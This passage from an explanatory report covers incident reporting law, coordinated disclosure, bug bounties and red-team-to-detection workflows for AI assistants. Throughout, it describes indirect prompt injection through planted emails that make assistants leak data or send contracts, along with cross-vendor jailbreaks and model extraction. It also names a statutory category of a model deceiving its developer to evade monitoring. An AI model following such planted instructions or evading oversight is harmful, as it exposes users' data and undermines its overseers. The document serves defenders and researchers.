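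CIRCIA, a US law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, needs a final rule before private companies must report. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that it was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Companies would have 72 hours to report from when they reasonably believe a reportable incident has occurred, which is close to the GDPR's test. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft text isn't public, so companies don't know how far CISA changed its 2024 proposal on who must report and which incidents count.

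### Leaks and copied models under the state AI laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act sound as if they should cover attacks on AI systems. Both require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. California lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
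- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A prompt injection that leaks customer data fits none of these. The attacker gets the contents of emails or files but does not take or alter the model's weights. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, through means such as help with a weapon of mass destruction. An ordinary leak is therefore only a data breach under these laws. The affected company probably isn't covered anyway, because SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations,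 and most deployers only use such models.

Model extraction through an API doesn't fit either. A distiller obtains the model's answers but not its weights. The technique that recovered one layer of a commercial model comes closer, since a layer consists of weights, but nobody was injured. Even stealing all of a model's weights would count under California's first category only if it led to death or injury. If someone later used a distilled copy to cause a disaster, it's unclear whether the law would connect that harm to the original developer's model.

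New York's act, as amended before taking effect, closely follows California's definitions, so the answer there is probably the same. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader and listed theft of model weights where it increased the risk of critical harm. Summaries written that summer may therefore describe duties the final law doesn't contain.

If an incident meets the definition, a large developer covered by both laws has three days to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California. California also requires a report within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, when an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. These laws give the state early notice of rare disasters, but they don't provide regulators with a count of prompt injections or distillation campaigns. Neither law would have required the detailed accusations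 that Anthropic published in 2026.

### The deadlines in the 400-mailbox case

In the invented case of one hostile email in 400 mailboxes, the email arrived on Monday 7 December 2026. The alert came at 14:00 on Wednesday 9 December, and at 18:00 that day the analyst first read customers' names in the leaked web addresses. The company is American, has no establishment in the EU, and sells to people in France, Germany and California.

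| Notice | Does it apply? | Clock starts | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, to the French and German authorities | Yes, unless risk is unlikely | Wednesday 9 December, 18:00 | Saturday 12 December, 18:00 |
| GDPR, to the affected people | If high risk is likely | When the company finds that risk | As soon as reasonably feasible |
| California, to residents | Only if the data includes a listed type | Wednesday 9 December | 8 January 2027 |
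| California, to the attorney general | If it notifies more than 500 residents | Day it tells the residents | 15 days later |
| NIS2 | Only for a covered service with a significant incident | Awareness of the significant incident | Warning after 24 hours, notification after 72 |
| DORA | Only for a financial firm with a major incident | Classification as major | 4 hours later |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not for the deployer, possibly for the assistant's vendor | Vendor's awareness of exploitation | Warning after 24 hours |
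| EU AI Act, CIRCIA, SB 53 and RAISE | No | None | None |

The company could argue that the clock started at 18:00, because at 14:00 the request to an unfamiliar server was only grounds for suspicion. The two analysts who worked during those four hours should record what they did, in case an authority asks. A cautious company would count from 14:00 and send the notice on Saturday morning. The clock wasn't running during the 53 hours before the alert, because nobody was aware of the leak, but the authorities may ask why detection took that long.

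The same data can trigger one law and not another. Three of the web addresses contained customers' names and order values, which are personal data under the GDPR because it covers any information about an identifiable person. California's breach law lists combinations, such as a name with a Social Security number, with a medical record, or with an account number and the code that opens the account, as well as an email address with its password. A name with an order value isn't on the list, so the company might have to notify two European authorities about those three sessions and nobody in California.

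The fifth session could change that. Its logs were incomplete, so the team assumed all twelve documents in the context had leaked. Suppose one was a payroll file with the Social Security numbers of 900 California residents. The state's law applies when a business reasonably believes an unauthorised person acquired the data, and the company can't rule that out. It would probably write to all 900 and send a sample letter to the attorney general. With a complete log, it might have found that the request contained only one line from a delivery schedule.

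If a contractor ran the assistant for the company and saw the alert first, the GDPR would require the contractor to tell the company without undue delay. California requires a business that holds data for someone else to tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. The company would then notify the authorities and the affected people, unless it had authorised the contractor to do so on its behalf, and it would remain legally responsible either way.

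### Sharing information voluntarily

Mandatory notices mostly cover harm to people and services. Other defenders need the technical details, such as the wording of the hostile email and the server it pointed to, but they usually get them only if someone chooses to share them.

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* describes how AI providers, developers and users can voluntarily report actual or suspected incidents and vulnerabilities to the US government. CISA published it in January 2025, after exercises with government agencies and AI companies. A checklist covers how the sender noticed the problem, which AI systems it affects, the technical indicators and what the sender has done about it. The sender uses Traffic Light Protocol labels to mark how widely the information may be shared, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). CISA's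 analysts then check the report, combine it with what they already know, and can pass a version on to companies, other agencies or foreign partners within those limits.

In the 400-mailbox case, the company could send the planted text, the sender's details and the address of the attacker's server. It should leave out the leaked customer records, because other defenders don't need them. US law also requires a company to remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.

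The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main legal protection for this kind of sharing. It shields companies from some lawsuits and competition claims when they share threat indicators in the way it prescribes, and exempts what they give the government from public records requests. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a stopgap kept the law in place only until 11 December 2026, two days after the alert in the invented case. In early November, three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew it for another ten years, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

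Even while the act remains in force, it may not cover everything an AI provider wants to exchange. It protects information about cybersecurity threats, and its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. Indicators from stolen keys should qualify. Information about a paying customer who trains a rival model on the provider's outputs is less clearly covered, though the provider could argue that a business contract isn't a consumer agreement.

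Mascellino reports that information sent to CISA voluntarily can also be protected from disclosure under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, which rests on an older law and doesn't depend on that act. The sender has to ask for the protection, and the information has to concern critical infrastructure, so a report about a power company's assistant is much more likely to qualify than one about an online shoe shop's.

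CISA changed its reporting form on 9 November 2026. According to Mascellino, the form now includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and describes activity using terms from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Indirect prompt injection is hard to place in these categories because it needs no malware and the planted text deceives a model, not a person. Someone filling in the form should choose the nearest category and also describe the planted text in plain words, or CISA's analysts may not connect the report with similar attacks.

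In October 2024 MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, and several security, technology and financial companies started a separate scheme for AI incidents, called AI Incident Sharing. Any organisation can use a web form to report an attack or accident involving an AI system. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the result with a vetted group of members, and organisations that contribute may be considered for membership. MITRE isn't a regulator, so reporting to it carries less risk of enforcement but doesn't satisfy any of the legal deadlines.

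It is hard to judge how well either route works. NIST staff took their working definition of an AI incident from the JCDC playbook, which suggests that people read it, but that is weak evidence of how many companies have used its procedure. MITRE's reports go to members, so an outsider can't count them or see whether a warning prevented a second attack. A company deciding whether to take part could ask for an anonymised example of a report that led other members to change their defences.

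The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and other sectors already use such centres to exchange warnings. The plan gave no opening date and didn't specify who could submit reports or how the centre would protect them. A security team should confirm that a centre is accepting reports, and on what terms, before naming it in a playbook.

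### People outside the contract

An assistant's leak can harm people who don't know the assistant exists. Suppose a supplier emails its drivers' home addresses to a customer, and the customer's assistant leaks them. Whether anyone must tell the drivers depends on the customer's legal role. If the customer uses the addresses for its own purposes, it is a controller and must tell the drivers when the leak creates a high risk. If it only handles the addresses for the supplier, it must tell the supplier, which then decides whether it must tell the drivers. If the risk isn't high, the drivers may never hear about the leak, even though the authority does.

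The supplier has less protection than its drivers because the GDPR protects people and doesn't entitle a company to be told that its prices have leaked. The supplier may learn of the leak only if its contract with the customer requires notice. Suppliers that send confidential material to customers that use AI assistants should check that their confidentiality clauses cover leaks as well as deliberate disclosure.

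The federal guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October lists ten practices, including coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The agencies also advise organisations to set up a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". That criticism is too strong if it means that the agencies forgot about victims. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells cloud incident response, and so has a commercial interest in potential victims preparing for attacks.

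But these practices are voluntary and written for the organisation running the agent, so a victim can't use them to demand an answer. They mainly cover control incidents, and a leak caused by a planted email isn't normally one. The victim of an agent's break-in can still follow NIST's ordinary incident response guide.

Coordination also can't begin until the operator notices what its agent did. Slow detection caused most of the delay in telling the Philadelphia police about the false tip. None of the deadlines in the tables would clearly have applied, because the tip leaked no personal data and injured nobody. A channel for outside reports can help an operator notice sooner, if the victim knows whom to contact. An agent that fills in forms on other people's websites could therefore identify its operator in the request.

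According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude. Those customers are in a worse position because the companies that owed them an explanation had hidden the transfer. Anthropic had no contract with most of the people affected and may not have been able to identify them. When a provider can identify the owner of an exposed password, it can warn that person directly without first finding out whether the law requires it.

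## Reporting and publishing flaws in AI systems

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw to whoever can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. For example, outside researchers privately reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published in June, after the fix. Many vendors also run bug bounties, which pay finders whose reports meet published rules.

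Most of the procedure works for AI products as it does for other software. It is harder to apply when a flaw works only some of the time, when the vendor fixes a flaw on its server without customers noticing, or when several vendors' models share a weakness. Finders and vendors also disagree about whether a bad answer is a vulnerability.

### Making a report

Someone who finds a flaw first needs to know where to report it. Many companies give this information in a short file called security.txt, at a standard address on their website. Anthropic's file links to a reporting form and a disclosure policy. It also has an expiry date, 31 December 2026, so readers can check whether it's out of date.

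A flaw in an AI product may come from a model made by another company. Someone who hijacks a Copilot conversation may have found a weakness in Microsoft's software or in an OpenAI model underneath it, and an outsider usually can't tell which. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* directs reports about OpenAI's models to OpenAI. It makes sense to report first to the company whose product leaked data, because it can close the route the data took, and to ask whether it will inform the model's provider.

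The right contact also depends on the type of flaw. Anthropic takes reports of technical flaws through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and reports of jailbreaks by email. Google prefers to receive complaints about content through the feedback button in the product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that the button also captures the model version and the user's context, which engineers need to diagnose the problem. OpenAI has a separate encrypted form for security incidents, so someone who sees an attack under way doesn't have to file it as a bug.

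A report on an AI flaw should include the time of each test, the product and model version, everything the model read, its raw output, and the number of attempts and successes. Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID, which identifies the exchange. The finder should stop testing as soon as the flaw is clear. Anthropic forbids attacks on other people's accounts and tells researchers not to keep any data they come across. A finder can stay within those limits by creating a second account, filling it with invented documents, and attacking that.

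Anthropic and Microsoft ask researchers to label their tests. Anthropic asks for the researcher's HackerOne name in each request, and Microsoft asks for a set string of letters in the test account's name where possible. These labels help investigators distinguish tests from real attacks.

OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, and Anthropic promises to do so within the same period. The acknowledgement confirms only that someone has received the report. The vendor should also use it to ask for missing details before the finder's test session expires.

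### Reproducing a flaw that works only sometimes

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024), Brown and Jaycox, who worked on Google's programme, describe well-written reports with clear video that their staff still couldn't reproduce. When an attack fails, the staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need 299 independent tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once.

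To qualify for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, a prompt injection must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time" (OpenAI, 2026). This makes reports quicker to check, but a success rate is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works on one assistant in ten would not qualify, yet if an attacker sent it to 400 employees, it would work on about 40 of their assistants.

Short tests can also lead to the wrong decision about whether a flaw is eligible. An attack with a true success rate of 40 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of working at least five times out of ten, which would make it look eligible. The finder and the vendor should agree on the number of runs before they discuss the result.

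Brown and Jaycox add that a flaw may disappear and reappear as a model's training changes. A vendor that can't reproduce a report should therefore mark it "not reproduced" instead of "invalid", keep the test, and run it again on each new model.

### What the vendors accept and pay for

The four vendors mostly decide whether a prompt injection qualifies by its effect on people other than the attacker. Microsoft normally pays nothing for injections that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". A user who makes Copilot send a colleague's mail to a stranger may therefore earn a large reward, but not one who only tricks it into being rude.

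Kotheimer and Di Bartolo's *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a presentation by Google staff at the DEF CON 34 conference, says that the programme covers data leaks and harmful actions caused by indirect prompt injection. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. In October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections were out of scope, but it also listed data exfiltration and changes to a victim's account as in scope.

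OpenAI runs two public bug bounty programmes. The Safety Bug Bounty covers an attacker's text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent, and it pays up to $7,500, Quinn reported for the news site Digit. The Security Bug Bounty covers conventional flaws, and its top award was $100,000 when the safety programme opened in March 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the increase in November.

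Anthropic's public rules, dated May 2026, cover flaws in "our infrastructure and code", including ways to get past the permission prompt that Claude Code, its coding agent, shows before running a command. The rules don't mention prompt injection, but an injection that bypassed the permission prompt would probably qualify. However, Anthropic warned that it was already working on a broader fix and would probably close many such reports as duplicates.

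| Company | Qualifying prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Harms another user's security | Content issue, normally unpaid | $250 to $30,000 |
| Google | Leaks sensitive data or takes a harmful action | Not in the public programme | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI | Hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time | Private programmes only | Up to $7,500 for safety flaws and $172,000 for security flaws |
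| Anthropic | No explicit rule | Separate programme, by application | No general scale in the public rules |

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to assess. Two jailbreaks with different wording may or may not be the same discovery, which is a problem for a programme that pays only the first reporter. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

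Companies pay for jailbreaks they consider dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its private reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is a single prompt method that defeats the company's whole set of biological safety tests. The new reward is more than six times the maximum that the Safety Bug Bounty pays for hijacking somebody's agent. In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a similar discovery. OpenAI's programme and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders learn little about what participants find.

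The type of flaw can affect payment as much as the harm it causes. In Microsoft's consumer programme, a top-quality report of a critical flaw earns $30,000 if Microsoft classes the flaw as code injection, $12,000 as information disclosure and $8,000 as "inference manipulation", its category for prompt injection. A report that fits several categories gets the highest single award. Finders can therefore benefit from describing everything the attack can do, including any ordinary software flaw it uses.

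Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product in the EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak cases, isn't in the consumer programme. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to researchers taking part in a live hacking event. Others may still be paid under Microsoft's "In Scope By Default" policy, which, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, rewards important research outside the traditional programmes.

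Some reporting rules also cover model extraction and API abuse. OpenAI accepts reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, and of ways to evade bans or bypass controls on automated use. Google pays up to $5,000 for reports of flaws that allow model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Someone who copies a model through distillation could gain far more, so the award will mainly attract people who would have reported the flaw anyway.

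A test based on security impact still leaves hard cases. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an assistant give a customer a fraudster's phone number instead of their bank's. No data has left the system and no tool has run, so Microsoft might class it as a content issue, although the customer may lose their savings. Anyone reporting such a case should describe the likely victim and loss. The vendor should pass the report to a team that can act on it, even if the bounty team can't pay.

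### Rating the flaw

Vendors often use their own severity scale alongside CVSS. Microsoft describes its scale as guidelines. A November 2024 version rates a prompt injection critical if it can steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and important if the user has to click. Copying a model's confidential architecture or weights through its answers is also critical. The scale doesn't count extracting the system prompt as a vulnerability. SearchLeak needed a click, yet Microsoft called it critical, so the company had either changed the scale by then or considered other factors.

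CVSS has no setting for how often an attack works, so a customer cannot learn the success rate from the score. The closest setting is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. If SearchLeak had worked one time in ten and Microsoft had therefore changed the complexity to high, the value for complexity in the version 3.1 formula would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.44. That would have lowered exploitability from 2.835 to 1.620 and the total score from 6.5 to 5.3 (5.215 rounded up). An assessor could also reasonably keep the complexity low, because an attacker can repeat a failed attempt with almost no effort.

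The published CVSS score describes the flaw in general, so it is the same for a company whose assistant can read only public brochures and one whose assistant is connected to payroll. CVSS leaves it to each organisation to adjust the score for its own circumstances.

CVSS suits harmful content less well, because it measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and dangerous medical advice may damage none of them. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* recommends CVSS for many AI security findings but calls for a custom scale, based on each customer's worst outcomes, for misleading answers and similar safety findings. Intigriti runs a bug bounty platform and would benefit from handling more kinds of report, but it is right that CVSS doesn't cover these safety findings well.

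### Fixing a hosted service and assigning a CVE

For software that customers install, a fix comes as a new version, and each customer can see whether they have it. The vendor of a hosted assistant can change a filter, a permission or the model itself overnight without outsiders noticing. The change protects every customer at once, but they can't check it and may never learn that they were exposed. The finder should ask to test the fix before publishing the flaw, using reworded attacks as well as the original.

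A CVE number is a shared identifier for a flaw. Approved organisations, including OpenAI and Microsoft, assign the numbers for their own products. OpenAI's policy is to assign them for important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, but "generally not" for flaws on its servers. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model safety problems. A flaw that leaks data from ChatGPT's online service might therefore get no number, while a similar flaw in an installed app could get one.

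Since June 2024, Microsoft has instead published CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install, which is why EchoLeak has a CVE number. The CVE Program's rules allow both policies. Since August 2024, they have barred organisations that assign CVE numbers from refusing one solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. They also encourage assigning one when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people outside the vendor need to assess their risk.

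Comparing the security of two assistants by counting their CVEs would be a mistake, because a vendor that assigns CVEs to its server flaws will have a longer list than one that fixes them silently. For a hosted service, a CVE is mainly useful for telling customers to check their logs, and they can't do that without knowing the affected dates and the route the data took.

### Publishing

OpenAI asks finders to keep a flaw confidential while it works on a fix, and then to agree on a publication date. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, for which its rules set no deadline. Brown and Jaycox sum up Google's attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence", though Google also requires time to repair a flaw before it will pay.

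Vendors have less reason to fix a flaw quickly if they control when it is published. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates between finders and vendors, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. It can change the date in unusual cases. A finder who wants a deadline should propose it in the first report, because a dispute is harder to settle once the vendor has missed a deadline it was never told about.

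### The Carlini disclosure

The best-known disclosure of a model extraction flaw is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of commercial language models through ordinary API access. Copying that layer completely from two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, cost them less than $20.

The team told every service it knew to be vulnerable. It also told several popular services that resisted this attack, in case a variation worked on them. The team got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layer from its models. OpenAI helped confirm the results, and the team then deleted the data from the attack. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

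In March 2024, the researchers published their full method and discussed possible defences. They had also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model, but left it out at OpenAI's request. Other researchers could study the weakness, while OpenAI kept private a detail the public didn't need.

In OpenAI's logs, this work could have looked much like a competitor's extraction attempt. The difference was that it had prior approval, so the security team needed to know about that approval. The API changes made extraction harder but were not shown to prevent it, so they did not resolve the problem as clearly as a patch would. The attack exposed OpenAI's secrets rather than its customers', so customers had little to do, and the argument for a CVE is weaker than it is for an assistant that leaks email.

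### Flaws that several vendors share

Carlini's team had to work out for itself which companies to contact. CERT/CC identifies them for many people who find flaws. In January 2024, after months of work with graphics chip makers, CERT/CC helped publish LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a chip's memory, including a language model's answers. The established procedure worked well because the flaw was in identifiable products whose makers had security teams.

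A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is harder to handle because each company can adjust only its own. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreak methods that worked, with almost the same wording, on services including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek. CERT/CC considered each method minor by itself but was concerned that so many products had the same weakness.

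CERT/CC staff described their earlier cases in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024). They found that much existing practice carries over, because AI systems are still software. The difficulties arose largely because many AI developers and researchers had little experience of coordinated disclosure and didn't agree on what a vulnerability was.

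Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue for a wider system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They use the word "flaw" for safety problems and other undesirable effects as well as security holes, so that a finder doesn't have to settle the definition before reporting. They make three proposals:

- a standard report form, with rules of conduct for researchers
- company programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect researchers legally
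- shared infrastructure to send each report to all the companies it may concern

The strongest argument for a common reporting channel is that flaws transfer between models. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in one company's model may be the only person who knows that it also works on five other companies' models. Without a common channel, the researcher has to find six contacts and follow six sets of rules. Deployers may hear nothing, although they are often the ones who gave the model access to private data.

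The proposal also has drawbacks. Each additional recipient could leak a flaw before it is fixed. A broad definition will bring in complaints that engineers cannot act on, and companies have reason to resist a form that invites them. The third proposal could start with attacks that move data or trigger actions, since the four vendors already treat many of those as security flaws. It could add jailbreaks once companies agree on how to compare them.

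### Legal protection for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. Anthropic offers one for good-faith research but reserves the "sole determination" of who qualifies. Microsoft has one for its bounty programmes. In January 2026, HackerOne published standard safe harbour terms for AI research, which its client companies can adopt.

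These promises bind only the companies that make them. A researcher who tests whether a planted Slack message can hijack an assistant may also break Slack's terms, which the assistant's vendor can't waive. OpenAI tells researchers who test MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third party involved.

A company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution either. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law, but this guidance to prosecutors gives researchers no legal right. Because the policy concerns security flaws, it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racist answers or bad medical advice. In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to create a specific exemption for research into generative AI's trustworthiness, though an older exemption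 for security research remained. Portugal went further in December 2025 by writing protection for security researchers into its cybercrime law, under strict conditions, including prompt reporting.

Researchers also risk losing their accounts. Prompts that test a safeguard look like attempts to defeat it, and an automatic system may ban the sender before anyone reads the report. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies protect good-faith researchers from suspension as well as lawsuits. Anthropic's public safe harbour covers legal action but doesn't mention bans, so a researcher who depends on an account for other work should test from a separate one.

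### Too many reports

AI has made it easy to produce a plausible report of a flaw that doesn't exist. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its bounty programme for open-source software. Google blamed a surge of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that the code-hosting site GitHub split its programme into public and private ones.

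Those floods concern ordinary software, but false reports about AI behaviour can take even more work to reject. An engineer can often see that a claimed bug is impossible by reading a few lines of code. Checking a claim that an assistant sometimes leaks data may take hundreds of test runs, and even then the engineer has only shown that any leak is rare.

In its first year of taking reports on generative AI products, Google received over 140, and roughly one in six led to a change, about the same share as in its other programmes. The tools for writing such reports have since improved greatly, so the 2024 rate may no longer hold.

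Vendors have started to ask for more proof. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close reports that an AI wrote without a person checking them. A private programme for researchers with a good record saves more time but keeps out newcomers, including a customer who finds a real leak by accident. Vendors could instead rerun each submitted attack automatically and have people read only the reports whose attacks succeed at least once. This would still miss some attacks that rarely succeed, so vendors should run an attack more times when the report describes greater harm.

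AI developers also report flaws they find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits the company to pacing its reports to what maintainers can handle and to suggesting fixes where it can. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI based a five-stage disclosure plan on its experience with flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Under the plan, the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first.

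### Publishing before a full fix exists

The PHP case also shows the danger of early publicity. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Fixes for PHP were at least on the way, but no vendor has a general fix for prompt injection, so waiting for a full fix before publishing would keep some findings secret indefinitely.

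Keeping a weakness secret also puts people at risk, because an attacker may find it independently and deployers who haven't heard of it will keep connecting the assistant to private files. In most of the published leaks, the vendor could close the particular route the data took. Once that route is closed, the finder can reasonably publish, although the model will still follow some planted instructions.

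When an attack can't be stopped by closing a specific route, as with a jailbreak that works on many models, the finder can publish in two steps. The finder first publicly names the affected products, explains what an attacker could do and recommends ways to limit the damage, such as removing a tool. The finder shares the exact wording of the attack privately with vendors and with defenders who need it for testing, and may publish it later. This works less well than it does for ordinary software, because a skilled attacker may reconstruct the wording from a general description. Vague warnings also make the finder's claims hard to check, which matters because some finders have a product to sell.

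### When a report becomes an incident

A confirmed report proves that an attack was possible. Somebody then has to search the old logs to find out whether anyone used the attack before the finder did. This search is also needed when the company's own red team finds the flaw.

The vendor should save the relevant logs as soon as the report looks credible. If it keeps logs for 90 days and takes 60 days to repair the flaw, a search started after the repair can look back only 30 days before the report arrived. A copy made on the day the report arrived would cover all 90. A large service can't copy everything, but it can save the sessions in which the assistant used the affected feature or sent a request along the reported route.

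The team should search for the attack's behaviour as well as the finder's exact words. For example, it could look for answers that put private text into an image URL after the assistant read an outside email. The team then uses the account labels and dates in the report to remove the finder's own tests, and treats the remaining matches as possible attacks until someone has read them.

Vendors may not have stored prompts from zero-retention customers, so they need to tell those customers the affected dates and what pattern to look for in their own logs. If a vendor fixes a flaw without issuing a CVE or a notice, these customers have no reason to check their logs, which may expire before the finder publishes.

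If the search finds earlier use of the flaw, the vendor opens an incident, and the legal deadlines for exploited flaws and leaked data may begin. If it finds nothing, the vendor should record which logs, dates and patterns it searched. "No matching requests since 1 March, with file downloads not logged" is more useful to a customer than "no evidence of exploitation".

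## Turning red-team findings into detection and response

Red teaming is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. When a company's testers make its assistant leak data, they know exactly what they sent and when, so the company can study the leak with much better evidence than it would have after a real attack. The findings help responders only if somebody turns them into something responders use, such as an alert or a playbook step.

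### One finding from test to retest

In an invented example, a sales team's assistant reads employees' mail and a shared folder of contracts, and can send email. A red team tests a copy with the same settings and a folder of made-up contracts. The tester, posing as an employee, asks only for a reply about delivery dates. In 12 of 80 attempts, text in a customer's email makes the assistant send that customer a contract as well.

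*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the template Microsoft's AI red team uses to record its findings. The template covers the system, the actor the testers imitated, the techniques they used, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. The actor can be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into the failure by accident. Where possible, the team matches techniques to ATT&CK and to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, which makes it easier for an analyst to find existing alerts for the same technique.

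The template has no entry for how often an attack worked or how much data it could reach. A responder needs both, so the company adds them to its record:

| Entry | What the company records |
|---|---|
| System | Sales assistant, with its model version, system prompt version and permissions |
| Conditions | Email from outside; employee asks for a reply; no approval needed before sending |
| Success rate | 12 of 80 attempts, each in a new session |
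| Reachable data | Every contract in the live folder, and the employee's mail |
| Weakness | The mail tool accepts any file and any recipient |
| Impact | Confidential contracts leave the company |
| Test traces | Times, accounts and session identifiers for all 80 attempts |
| Severity and owner | High; the manager responsible for the assistant |

A success rate of 15 per cent is a weak reason to lower the severity, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For ten emails, that is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 per cent. The 15 per cent is also a rough estimate from eighty attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 24 per cent. The company therefore bases the severity mainly on what is in the contracts folder.

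The red team shouldn't be responsible for resolving its findings. At Microsoft it only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. The sales company needs an engineer to restrict the mail tool and an analyst to write an alert, because an engineer who has blocked one route may consider the job done. One manager is responsible for both tasks, and the engineer turns off attachments until they are finished.

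The analyst starts by searching the live assistant's logs for the same behaviour. Over 90 days, the assistant emailed contracts to outsiders 1,900 times. In 26 cases, it had just read an email from the recipient, and the employee hadn't asked it to send a document. The analyst reads all 26 and finds that in 25 of them, customers had asked for their own contracts. The other contract went to an address nobody recognises, so the company opens an incident.

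This search also predicts how many false alarms an alert would raise. Twenty-six matches in 90 days is about two a week, few enough for a person to read. The analyst tests the alert on the 12 known leaks in the red team's logs, and it catches 11. It misses one in which the assistant copied the contract's text into the message instead of attaching the file, so the analyst extends the alert to message text and searches the old logs again.

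The team then updates the playbook. CoSAI recommends that every playbook cover the type of incident, detection, triage, containment, eradication and recovery, and communication. The analyst adds the new alert and the query that finds related sessions. If a contract has left the company, whoever is on duty must now phone the sales director at any hour, and may turn off attachments without asking permission. The lawyers add a draft letter to customers whose contracts have leaked.

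A regression test checks that an old fault hasn't returned. To test the mail restriction, a script uses the mail tool on a test copy to try to send a contract to an unapproved address. The tool follows a fixed rule, so if even one message gets through, the repair has failed. The company also runs the original email and reworded versions many times, as it would after a real leak. It should repeat these tests whenever the model, system prompt, tools or permissions change.

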